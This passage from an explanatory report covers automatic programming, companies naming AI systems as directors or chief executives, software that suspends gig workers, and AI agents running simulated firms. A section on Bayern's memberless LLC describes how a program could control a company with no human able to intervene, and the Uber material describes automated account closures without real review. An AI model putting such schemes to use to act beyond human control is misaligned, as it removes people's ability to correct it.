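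He divided the difficulties of software into two kinds, using terms from Aristotle. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as awkward languages or a long wait for computer time. Essential difficulties belong to the software itself, whatever the tools. Brooks traced them to four properties:

- **Complexity.** A large program contains few repeated parts, so making it bigger means adding different parts that affect each other.
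- **Conformity.** The program has to fit rules and systems that other people designed, often for no good reason.
- **Changeability.** Users of a successful program ask for more, and the program usually outlives the machine it was written for.
- **Invisibility.** No single drawing can show a program's structure in the way that a floor plan shows a building.

The arithmetic behind the prediction is the bottleneck formula with the accidental work taking no time at all. If a is the share of the work that is accidental, then:

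greatest possible gain = 1 / (1 − a)

| Accidental share of the work | Greatest possible gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Removing accidental difficulties can therefore give a tenfold gain only if they make up at least nine-tenths of all effort. Brooks believed that the conceptual work already took most of the time, which would limit the gain to less than a factor of two. In a later critique, *Against essential and accidental complexity*, Luu states more generally that if one part in X of the effort is essential, better technology can never give more than an X-fold gain.

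The same formula explains why earlier tools had produced large gains that could not be repeated. Brooks reported that most observers credited high-level languages such as FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. A gain that large requires at least 80 percent of a machine-language programmer's work to have been accidental, which is consistent with IBM's 1954 estimate that coding and debugging took more than three-quarters of the time.

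Brooks thought AI would help mainly by passing on the habits of the best programmers to inexperienced ones. He acknowledged that programs could already generate other programs for a few kinds of problems, such as sorting and solving differential equations. These problems had few parameters, many known methods for solving them, and explicit rules for choosing among those methods. He found it hard even to imagine how the technique could extend to ordinary software.

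The formula is correct, but Brooks did not provide measurements of the shares that go into it. The line between the two kinds of difficulty can also be redrawn. If a new tool removes some piece of work, anyone can say afterwards that the work was accidental, so no tool could ever be evidence against the theory. The limit also applies only to tools that do not help with the essential work. Brooks recommended several that do, including rapid prototyping, in which developers quickly build a rough version so that clients can find out what they want.

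In 1995, with a year of the decade left, he thought the prediction would probably hold. Language models came too late to disprove it, but they are relevant to the reasoning behind it.

### The reply from the field

*A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming* (Balzer, 1985) appeared within weeks of Parnas's essays, so it is unlikely to have been written as a reply, but it does answer them by defining the goal differently. Robert Balzer considered an automatic compiler only part of automatic programming. A complete system also needed a way to obtain the specification from the user and a way to check that it was the one the user intended. This definition makes the difficulty of writing specifications part of the research problem rather than an outside objection to it. Brooks cited the journal issue containing the paper as an example of the hopes he thought mistaken.

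Rich and Waters (1988), in *Automatic Programming*, gave up the most ambitious version of the idea. They called it the "cocktail party" description, which Aalto University's *Automated Software Engineering* reproduces. It begins "There will be no more programming". In it, users who know only their own field write a brief requirement and receive an efficient program. Rich and Waters replied that a system has to know about the user's field just to understand such a requirement. They also thought a complete requirement was impossible at the start, because customers can't say in advance what they really want.

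They described three practical approaches, each of which gives up part of the cocktail-party promise. Researchers can raise the level of programming languages, but a programmer must still use them. They can automate everything within a narrow field, or they can build an assistant, as the MIT project did. An assistant would spend as much effort on changing requirements as on carrying them out.

The defenders agreed with the sceptics about specifications but thought a machine could help with them. In the 1980s they had little evidence for this. To help with requirements, a machine needed knowledge of payroll, aviation or whatever the program was for, and researchers had to enter that knowledge by hand. Brooks saw the same problem with expert systems, programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists. Their developers first had to find an expert who could explain his or her own methods.

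### What language models have changed

Language models have removed that obstacle, since they learn about both programming and its applications from existing text and code. They also write ordinary business software, which has none of the neat properties that Brooks thought necessary. Weber's exam-grading application, for instance, is much closer to Brooks's "ordinary software system" than to a sorting program.

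Parnas's dilemma is also somewhat weaker now. A request in plain English can describe a result without a method, and a language model will often choose a reasonable method. English used this way differs from a higher-level programming language because a language model fills the gaps in a request with guesses, whereas a compiler needs a complete program and rejects a line it can't interpret. This makes the model useful to people who can't program, but it also means that the user may not know which decisions the model has made.

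The sceptics' case about specifications has held up much better. Weber's report for students met its specification and was still wrong, which is the kind of failure they described. Brooks had argued that even a perfect proof that a program meets its specification would leave the hardest part, getting the specification right, still to be done. Language models do make one of his remedies much easier to use. If a rough version takes only days, a client can try several before settling on one, so faster coding may indirectly reduce the essential work.

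Brooks's formula still limits the gain from a tool that only writes and tests code. If the 53 percent of the week that SAP's developers spent writing, debugging and running tests took no time at all, they would finish their work 2.13 times as fast. The formula allows for a tenfold gain, but only if AI also takes over much of the design, the discussion with customers and the other work that fills the remaining 47 percent.

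Parnas wrote that requirements are easy to settle in advance only for people who have built a similar system before, which fits Liang's point about novel work. A language model has learned from many ordinary web applications, so it can make sensible guesses about what a new one needs. But neither the model nor the client has earlier examples to go on for a system unlike any before it, such as the missile defence software.

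## Companies that named an AI as director or chief executive

Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do a chief executive's work by 1985. Business leaders have made similar forecasts since 2017, and a few companies claim to have already appointed an AI as director or chief executive.

### Forecasts from 2017 to 2026

In April 2017 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, told a conference of entrepreneurs that in 30 years a robot would probably be on the cover of Time magazine as the best chief executive, according to CNN's *Jack Ma* (2017). Hunter-Hart's *In 30 Years, the Best CEO Could Be a Robot* reports that he thought a robot would remember more, count faster and not get angry with competitors. These strengths have little to do with persuading employees or a board. Ma was not recommending the change. "Machines should only do what humans cannot," he said, as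 quoted in Ramli's *Alibaba's Jack Ma Sees Decades of Pain as Internet Disrupts Economy*. His deadline is 2047, but a magazine cover is a poor test because an editor could choose a robot that has no authority.

In 2023 edX, an online education company that sells courses in AI skills, published a survey in which 47 percent of executives said that "most" or "all" of the chief executive's role should be automated or replaced by AI. According to Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study*, the research firm that ran the survey questioned 1,600 Americans over two weeks in July. Half were senior executives, including more than 500 chief executives, and half were office workers. The firm invited people by email and paid respondents a small sum. Because the respondents chose to take part, they may not represent executives in general.

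The question was ambiguous, because an executive who wants software to do most of the tasks may still expect to keep the job. Andy Morgan, who ran edX's business division, interpreted the answers roughly this way, telling Fortune that AI would free up time for leadership and that "CEOs aren't going anywhere".

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the BBC in November 2025 that a chief executive's work might be one of the easier things for an AI to do one day. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had gone further in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, dated 17 October in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). Altman said it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO". When Cowen suggested that he meant only parts of the company, Altman replied, "No, the whole thing", according to the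 extract in Cowen's *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman* (2025). Altman also gave a timeline of a single-digit number of years, but press accounts differ on whether he meant one department or all of OpenAI.

The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO* reports that, eight months after the interview came out, Altman said on another podcast that people do not want an AI boss. The article presents this as a reversal, but the two statements are compatible if the first was about what AI will be able to do and the second about what people will accept, questions that Simon separated in 1960. Pichai and Altman both sell AI, so they have a commercial reason to describe it as capable of very senior work, although it is less obvious why they would use their own jobs as examples.

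### VITAL at Deep Knowledge Ventures

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm that invested in young biotechnology companies, announced that it had appointed a computer program to its board. The program was called VITAL, short for Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences. The partners said they were giving it "an equal vote on investment decisions", according to the firm's *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014). Their long-term goal was software that could choose a whole portfolio by itself.

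VITAL scanned a company's finances, clinical trials, intellectual property and earlier funding rounds, according to Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*. The firm advertised this as machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past examples. But an analyst at Aging Analytics, the British company that supplied VITAL, said in the same announcement that its programmers used fuzzy logic to estimate the chance of success because much of the necessary data was not public.

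Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be partly true. In an invented example, programmers write a rule that a company is risky if its patents are weak and its trials are at an early stage. The program might rate "weak patents" as 0.8 true and "early trials" as 0.6 true. A common way to combine two conditions is to take the lower number, so "risky" would be 0.6 true. Such a system can reach a verdict from rules that people wrote, without learning anything from past investments. Charles Groome of Deep Knowledge Ventures told Business Insider that VITAL was "not what you'd call AI at this stage".

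The firm later used more than 50 measures of risk. Its managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, said the team had found patterns that predicted failure but none that predicted success, according to Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, a reprint of a 2017 newspaper article.

The board's other members were five anonymous partners, and Kaminskiy was its head. Governance Intelligence's *Appointing AI to your board* (2014) explains that VITAL supplied its analysis before the partners made a decision. They could suggest the type of company it should analyse. Kaminskiy had also co-founded the Moscow research centre that helped to develop the software. Aging Analytics launched VITAL as a product at the time of the appointment and hoped to license it to other funds, so the publicity was useful to the supplier too.

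Even a real vote would have given VITAL little power. Voting alongside the five partners, it could have turned a 3–2 majority for an investment into a 3–3 tie, but it could not have won approval for an investment that three partners opposed. By 2017 Kaminskiy was describing a different arrangement, in which VITAL had only "observer status" but the partners had agreed not to invest without its support. If they kept to that agreement, VITAL could block an investment that all five wanted, which a single vote could not do. The partners could still end the agreement at any time, and VITAL could not spend money itself.

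It is unclear how strictly the board followed the agreement. According to Insigniam's *Tech Takeover in the Boardroom* (2020), Kaminskiy later said that the board was "more likely to pass" on a company if the program found several discrepancies, which suggests that the board treated the program's findings more as advice than as a veto.

According to Appier, Kaminskiy also credited VITAL with saving the firm from collapse by steering it away from "overhyped projects". This is hard to check, because an outsider would need to know what happened to the companies VITAL rejected and which of them the partners would otherwise have backed. Appier puts the failure rate of drugs in clinical trials at about 96 percent. If companies failed at the same rate, a program that rejected every company would be right 96 times out of 100, but it would also miss the four successes that a venture fund needs to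 cover its losses. Insilico Medicine, one of the two start-ups that VITAL helped to select in 2014, became a prominent developer of drugs designed with AI. One success is weak evidence, especially as people had chosen what the program assessed.

Kahn (2019) reported in *Learning to love the bot* that by 2019 the firm had changed its focus and stopped using VITAL, and that few companies had followed its example. Brian Uzzi of Northwestern University told Kahn that companies make too few major strategic decisions to train an algorithm on them. Language models partly avoid this problem because they learn from text about many other businesses. But a company that makes one large acquisition every few years still has little evidence about whether a model's advice on acquisitions is good.

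### Tang Yu and Mika

NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games and education company listed in Hong Kong, announced in August 2022 that Tang Yu would be the "rotating CEO" of its main subsidiary. Tang Yu was software shown as an animated woman. NetDragon said the software would speed up work processes, provide data for decisions and help to manage risk. The company did not publish a spending limit or a list of contracts Tang Yu could sign, and the parent company kept its human chairman and board.

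Some of this may have involved real decisions, such as approving routine expense claims under fixed rules. Ordinary office software does that in many companies. But a chief executive also decides what the rules should be, and NetDragon gave no example of Tang Yu doing so.

News reports later repeated the claim that NetDragon's shares had outperformed the Hang Seng Index, the main index of Hong Kong shares, after the appointment. Those shares are in the parent company, and their price also depends on its games, overseas education business and dividends. Nobody can tell from a few months of one company's share price what the price would have been without Tang Yu.

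Dictador, a rum brand with Colombian origins, also announced an AI chief executive in 2022. The chief executive, Mika, was a humanoid robot from Hanson Robotics, which also built the better-known Sophia. Its reported tasks included looking for potential customers and choosing artists to design bottles. Dictador told reporters in 2023 that human executives still made the major decisions and that Mika would not be firing anyone. Mika could give interviews and appear at events, which was probably more useful to a luxury brand than its help with management.

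### AI systems on boards since 2024

International Holding Company, the largest listed company in Abu Dhabi, announced in February 2024 that an AI system called Aiden Insight would join its board as a non-voting observer. G42, an AI company in the same city, developed the system to analyse data and advise the directors during meetings.

In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that its AI system, SKAI, would have a vote on its board. The fund holds the state's shares in major companies, including the national railway and a large uranium producer, so its board is much more important than VITAL's. SKAI draws on the fund's internal rules and earlier board decisions. The government is the fund's only shareholder and can change the board. Kazakhstan's general law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for humans, so it is doubtful whether SKAI's vote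 could legally settle a close decision. Minutes of a meeting in which SKAI's vote changed the result would be much better evidence of its authority than the announcement.

| System | Announced role | What it could do | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL, 2014 | Board member with an equal vote | Analyse companies and, by 2017, block investments by agreement | The five partners |
| Tang Yu, 2022 | Rotating chief executive of a subsidiary | Support work processes and decisions, with no published power to spend or sign | The parent company's managers and board |
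| Mika, 2022 | Chief executive | Look for customers and choose artists, with no power to dismiss staff | Human executives |
| Aiden Insight, 2024 | Board observer | Advise during meetings, without a vote | The board |
| SKAI, 2025 | Board member with a vote | Cast one vote of doubtful legal effect | The other directors and the government |

### Who may be a director or an officer

Delaware, where most of the largest US companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. Hong Kong lets some private companies have another company as a director, but a program is neither a person nor a company, so VITAL could not legally have been a director there.

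The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, but the others can be companies. Parliament passed a ban on most corporate directors in 2015, but governments did not bring it into force for years. In principle, a company that follows a program's instructions could therefore sit on a British board alongside a human director. The human director would still have a duty to exercise independent judgment, and would probably breach it by approving all the program's recommendations without reading them.

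British law also recognises "shadow directors", people whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. Software can't be a shadow director because it isn't a person, but whoever controls the software might be one. An owner who chooses the instructions for a program that the directors always obey could become legally responsible for running the company.

The law is looser about officers, the senior managers whom a board appoints, including the chief executive. Delaware leaves their titles and duties mostly to the company's bylaws and board, and its statute does not explicitly extend to them the rule that directors must be natural persons. British law does not require a company to have a chief executive. A board could therefore call a program its chief executive, but the program would still not be a legal person, so it could not own property, pay damages or owe duties to the company.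 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that officers owe the same duties of loyalty and care as directors. If a program with an officer's title caused a loss, a court would have to find a person responsible, most likely among the directors who had given the program its powers.

The rules on directors do not stop a program from doing most of a chief executive's work, as long as a human board appoints it, limits it and can switch it off. Under a US federal law of 2000, a contract can be valid even if an "electronic agent" made it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the company. A board could let a program order supplies, set prices and move money between departments, though laws on automated dismissal may restrict what it does with staff.

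### Bayern's company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that existing law might allow a company with no people in charge. His argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of business whose owners are called members. An LLC doesn't need a board, and its members can write most of its rules themselves in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern's procedure has four steps:

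1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC must do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers the program and any money or equipment it needs to the LLC.
4. The person resigns, leaving the LLC without members.

In this procedure, the LLC is the legal person, not the program, so the LLC can own property, make contracts and go to court. Its own agreement commits it to the program's decisions, and the founder has no right to intervene after resigning.

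The fourth step is the difficult one because, under a model law that many US states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can replace. He also suggested that a founder could avoid the problem by setting up two LLCs, making each the only member of the other, and then leaving both. Each LLC would then have a member that is not human.

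The lawyer Matthew Scherer (2018) rejected Bayern's reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. He argued that the statutes as a whole assume an LLC has members, and that courts would not infer such a radical result from a clause about dissolution. If a judge ever has to decide, Scherer's view seems more likely to prevail, because legislators wrote the 90-day rule for companies that had lost their last owner, and nothing suggests they meant to create companies that never need one. The two-company version is harder to dismiss on the wording alone, because a company can ordinarily be a member of an LLC.

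Lynn LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepted that the method could work and considered it dangerous. A program can't go to prison, and if the state seized one company's assets, the program might already control other companies. He doubted that legislators would close the loophole, because US states compete for company registration fees. A company registered in one state can generally do business in the rest, so a single permissive state would be enough. Bayern defended the idea against his critics in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019).

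The company would still depend on people in practice. The US tax authority requires a new company to name an individual as its "responsible party" when it applies for a tax number, and US banks must identify a person who controls each company that opens an account. A founder could supply a name and then leave, but the bank or the tax authority might later ask who had taken over. Courts can also order a company to dissolve.

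Something similar happened to The DAO, an investment fund that programmers launched in 2016. Programs on a blockchain, a record of transactions shared among many computers, carried out its rules, and people who bought tokens voted on where to invest. Appier describes how an attacker moved a third of the fund's money to another account within weeks. The programs had allowed the transfers. The money came back because most of the people running those computers, none of whom held an office in the fund, agreed to change the shared record. When Wyoming created a legal form for such organisations in 2021, it allowed a program to manage one only if the program could be modified.

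## Software that assigns, rates and dismisses workers

NetDragon and Dictador gave AI systems the title of chief executive but little power. Software at Uber, the American ride-hailing company, has no such title, but it assigns work to drivers, calculates their pay and has at times cut off their income. Using software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers is called "algorithmic management". It mainly automates the job of a supervisor, who applies company rules to individual workers, whereas a chief executive helps set those rules.

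### From the ride offer to the closed account

An Uber driver's working day starts with a trip offer from a system called "batched matching", which compares several nearby drivers and passengers at once. Suppose driver A is two minutes from the first passenger and three from the second, while driver B is three minutes from the first and nine from the second. If the system sent the nearest driver to whoever asked first, A would pick up the first passenger and B the second, and the passengers' waits would total 11 minutes. Swapping the drivers cuts the total to six. A human dispatcher could work this out for two cars but not for a whole city every few seconds.

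"Upfront pricing" sets the fare before the trip. Afterwards, the passenger can rate the driver, which changes the driver's average rating. Drivers later went to court to find out how these systems worked, according to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*.

Other software looks for fraud. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* describes two kinds of behaviour that it flagged: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. A flag could suspend the account at once, and a driver with a suspended account earns nothing from the app. This is roughly how the steps worked in Europe between 2018 and 2022:

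| Step | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a ride | Matched drivers with passengers | The driver accepted or declined |
| Setting pay | Calculated the fare | No supervisor set individual fares |
| Rating | Averaged the passengers' scores | Passengers gave the scores |
| Flagging | Looked for signs of fraud and low ratings | Staff chose what counted as a warning sign |
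| Suspending the account | Blocked some drivers automatically | The driver could dispute it afterwards |
| Closing the account | Closed some accounts by itself, according to the Dutch regulator | Staff reviewed every case, according to Uber |

The software took most of these steps alone, within limits people had set. Uber and the regulator disagree only about the last step, where a mistake harms the driver most.

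### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases against Uber and Ola, an Indian competitor. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, brought the appeal for the drivers. In one case, four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In the second, six UK drivers sought data from Uber. The third concerned data held by Ola, whose drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys, according to WageIndicator.

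The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where an exception allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human to reconsider it. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

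The court therefore had to decide whether each disputed step affected drivers significantly, and whether a person had really taken part. It found that several steps met the test for an automated decision, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and deactivating accounts over suspected fraud. Ride offers together determine what a driver earns, even if a single offer may seem trivial.

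Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the deactivations, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal judges found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court (2023), the London chambers of Jacob Turner, a barrister who assisted the drivers' side. The judges wanted evidence that the review had influenced the outcome. Uber's Risk team was supposed to talk to the driver before making the final decision, but Uber gave the court no examples of such conversations. WageIndicator's summary describes the review as meaningful in all cases, which matches the lower court's finding rather than the appeal court's.

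The court ordered Uber to give the deactivated drivers the personal data behind the decisions so they could check its accuracy. It also ruled that a company can't cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain an algorithm's decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a record kept by the EU agency that studies working conditions. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay two drivers €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day.

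In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced a much larger fine against Uber, €824,990,000, for automated deactivations of drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The complaints came from 171 drivers in France, but the Dutch regulator handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It concluded that Uber had deactivated accounts without meaningful human involvement and had not properly told drivers that a computer was making the decisions. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) reports that, according to the regulator, Uber has since changed its practices. Uber has appealed.

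Uber calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and drivers whom the software temporarily suspended for suspected fraud. Uber says those suspensions were usually brief. Neither side has published figures on how many drivers lost income or for how long, which would be a better measure of the harm.

### How common the software is elsewhere

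Ride-hailing is an extreme case because a driver may never meet a supervisor. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025) studied ordinary companies in a telephone survey for the OECD. In 2024, interviewers spoke to 6,047 middle managers at firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The managers answered questions about 15 kinds of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers.

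| Share of managers whose firms use the software | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 15 kinds | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instructing workers | About 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring workers | About 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating workers | About 90% | 35% | 11% |

The top row exaggerates how much managing the software does, because the OECD counts tools that only record working hours and tools that don't use AI. The 90 percent would include both a firm with a digital time clock and a firm whose software scores every phone call. The number of tools is more informative. In the US, 76 percent of managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 kinds of tool, while European firms most often had three to five.

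Companies were also more cautious about the decisions that matter most to workers. Across all six countries, 23 percent of managers reported software that rewards good performance and 14 percent reported software that penalises poor performance. The survey did not establish how often such software acts without a manager's approval, so these figures do not distinguish programs that recommend a warning from those that issue one.

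Sixty percent of managers using the software said they needed more analytical skills, and 32 percent said they needed more social skills, such as listening and resolving conflicts. This is consistent with the O-ring model, in which people spend the time a machine saves them on their remaining tasks. It is weak evidence about whether managers are losing their jobs, though, because the interviewers spoke only to managers who still had jobs.

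Newer figures from workers cover only those on platforms. In November 2026 Eurofound reported that over 40 percent of platform workers in the EU experienced intrusive surveillance, limited autonomy and game-like features such as points or challenges, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

### Speed, consistency and mistakes

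Employers value algorithmic management because it is fast and applies the same rule to everyone. In the OECD survey, 60 percent of managers said it had improved the quality of their decisions, mainly by giving them more information, speed and freedom to decide. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted in a legislative analysis (2026) that such systems can find patterns in enormous datasets and work at a scale no person could match. Speed also protects passengers on ride-hailing apps, since a driver who is overcharging them can continue until someone intervenes.

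But the managers were rating their own decisions, and nobody compared those decisions with the results. American managers commonly thought the software reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to think it had no effect or increased bias. Nearly two-thirds of managers using the software had at least one concern about it. The most common, at 28 percent, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

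Workers complain most about wrongful suspensions. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. These figures suggest that about one in seven of those surveyed had lost access to work over something they had not done. Simet and Bacciarelli work for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for stricter rules, and workers with a grievance may have been more willing to answer.

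A high error rate among suspended workers is plausible even if the software is quite accurate. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 drivers commit fraud. The software catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the honest drivers:

- 900 of the 1,000 dishonest drivers receive a flag.
- 990 of the 99,000 honest drivers receive one too.

More than half of the 1,890 flagged drivers are honest, because honest drivers far outnumber dishonest ones. At 20 minutes each, reviewing all the cases would take 630 hours, or about 16 weeks of one person's work. A platform could therefore review each case properly before closing an account, but it could not review every ride offer this way. The case for letting software act alone is much stronger for assigning rides than for dismissing drivers.

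Applying a rule consistently can also cause mistakes. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the food delivery company Deliveroo had unlawfully penalised riders through its scheduling system. Riders who missed work got less access to later shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike. A supervisor might have been less consistent, but could have asked why a rider was absent. Fear of a bad rating can affect safety too. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted rides they considered unsafe because refusing might put their accounts at risk.

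### Laws on dismissal by software

Europe and California are adding rules specifically for software that manages workers:

| Law | Who it protects | Main rule on automated management | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People in the EU, whether employed or not | Restricts significant decisions made by a computer alone | In force since 2018 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through platforms | Only a person may suspend or dismiss them | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
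| EU AI Act | Workers and job applicants affected by high-risk AI | Requires human oversight | Employment duties apply from 2 December 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Employees | Prohibits relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss | Applies from 1 July 2027 |

The Platform Work Directive covers about 43 million people. Platforms must explain how their automated systems judge workers, and they may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. If a platform directs and controls people's work, the directive presumes they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. For people already working through a platform on the directive's deadline, the presumption applies only from that date, according to Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

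Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, Europinione reports. Elsewhere, a driver generally can't rely on the directive against a private company until the government has put it into national law. The GDPR applies without such a law, so drivers in the other 23 countries can still use Article 22, as the French drivers did. Simet and Bacciarelli criticise governments for making workers establish their rights "one lawsuit at a time".

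The AI Act classes many systems for hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers as "high-risk". Employers will have to tell employees about the use of these systems and assign competent people to oversee them. The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but postponed them by 16 months. The duties will cover only some of the software in the OECD survey, because a simple rule such as "suspend anyone whose rating falls below 4.5" may not count as AI.

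California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a broader version the year before. One of his objections was that its limits on using customer ratings could stop companies from rewarding high performers (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He also thought the earlier bill would force employers to send notices about harmless tools.

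The new law bans employers from relying "solely" on software to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result, and the employee must receive written notice and can ask for a description of the data. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law does not define "primarily". But once the evidence in a case shows that the employer used such software, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though they can also ask a court for punitive damages and legal fees.

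The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), allows the reviewer to use the same data the software used. Such a review could miss the mistakes that matter most. If the software flags a detour that a driver took because of a closed road, the location data will confirm the detour without showing the reason. The Amsterdam judges addressed this problem more directly when they considered whether anyone had talked to the drivers.

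Legislators removed protections for gig workers from California's law before it passed, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). Platforms usually treat drivers as independent contractors, so the law would not help most of the people in the Amsterdam cases even if they lived in California.

Simon expected people to keep handling employee grievances because computers would be more valuable elsewhere. These laws reserve part of that work for people for a different reason, and would still apply if software became better at it. But if a human reviewer approves whatever the software recommends, the company is paying for a reviewer while the software still makes the decisions.

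### Companies that cut managers and credited AI

Some companies have cut managers' jobs as well as giving managers new software. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, announced that it would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. He wrote that AI tools allowed a much smaller team to do more. In an essay that spring, Dorsey and Roelof Botha, an investor and Block director, argued that companies have layers of managers mainly to pass information up and down, and that AI could do this instead. They proposed an organisation without a permanent layer of middle managers.

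The essay identifies a part of the manager's job that software could plausibly do. A language model can summarise what forty teams did last week faster than their managers can. But middle managers also settle disputes, train people and decide whose project gets more staff, and announcing the cuts was not evidence that AI had taken over any of this work. Many of those laid off managed nobody. Block had also grown quickly during the pandemic, so it might have cut jobs anyway. Its shares rose sharply after the announcement, which gives other chief executives a reason to offer the same explanation.

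Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that generative AI would shrink the company's office workforce over the next few years. Amazon then announced about 14,000 office job cuts in October and another 16,000 in January 2026, partly to remove layers of management. Many people connected the cuts with Jassy's message, but he said the October cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and blamed a company culture that had acquired too many layers.

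A company can remove managers without automating anything. A company with 1,000 employees needs 200 team managers if each team has five people, but only 100 if each team has ten. The remaining managers may work longer hours, give each person less attention or leave decisions to the team. To show that software replaced the other 100, the company would have to identify the tasks they did, show that software now does them, and report whether the results are as good.

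From 1 January 2027, a California law called SB 951 will apply to large layoffs caused wholly or substantially by AI or other automation, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Employers will have to state which occupations they are cutting, which job functions they are automating and what type of technology they are using, and the state will publish summaries. The notices will still depend on the employer's own account of why it made the cuts, but if a company credits AI when talking to investors and files an ordinary layoff notice, other people will be able to compare the two public statements.

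## AI models in charge of a simulated company

In a simulation, researchers can give an AI model nearly all of a chief executive's powers, because a bad decision loses no real money. The model can set every price and spend the whole bank balance without asking anyone.

### The Cambridge car company

In 2024 Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge asked 344 people to run a simulated American car maker. They gave the same job to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The human players were senior executives from a South Asian bank and students. They designed cars, set prices and reacted to the market, and a virtual board could dismiss them.

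The researchers reported in Harvard Business Review that GPT-4o beat the best human players on most business measures, but the virtual board fired GPT-4o sooner than it fired the best students. GPT-4o had tailored the company closely to current conditions, which left it poorly prepared when the simulated market collapsed, as the real one had during the pandemic. The best executives made a similar mistake.

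### How CEO-Bench works

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), from Princeton University, describes a much more detailed simulation. An agent spends 500 simulated days running NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent's score is the cash left on the last day, and the run ends in bankruptcy if cash falls below zero.

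The agent has 34 tools. It can set prices, buy advertising, fund research, rent computing capacity, negotiate with large customers and post on a simulated social network. It can also search a 19-table database of payments, cancellations, support requests and other records. The market contains 26 groups of customers, some of which stay hidden until the agent pays for market research. Each customer has a budget and a minimum quality they will accept at a given price, but the agent can't see either.

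The model can take any number of actions in each simulated week. At the start of the next week, the software that connects the model to its tools erases the record of those actions. It keeps only the standing instructions and a file of the model's own notes, so the model loses any plan it didn't write down.

### The effects of a price cut

Suppose NovaMind has 10,000 subscribers who each pay $25 a month and use $5 worth of computing, and the agent cuts the price to $20. The numbers are invented, but the steps follow the simulator's rules.

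Subscribers pay every 30 days, so the company loses $50,000 in revenue over the next month as they renew at the lower price. It used to keep $20 per subscriber after computing costs, or $200,000 a month. It now keeps $15, so it needs 13,334 subscribers to keep the same amount.

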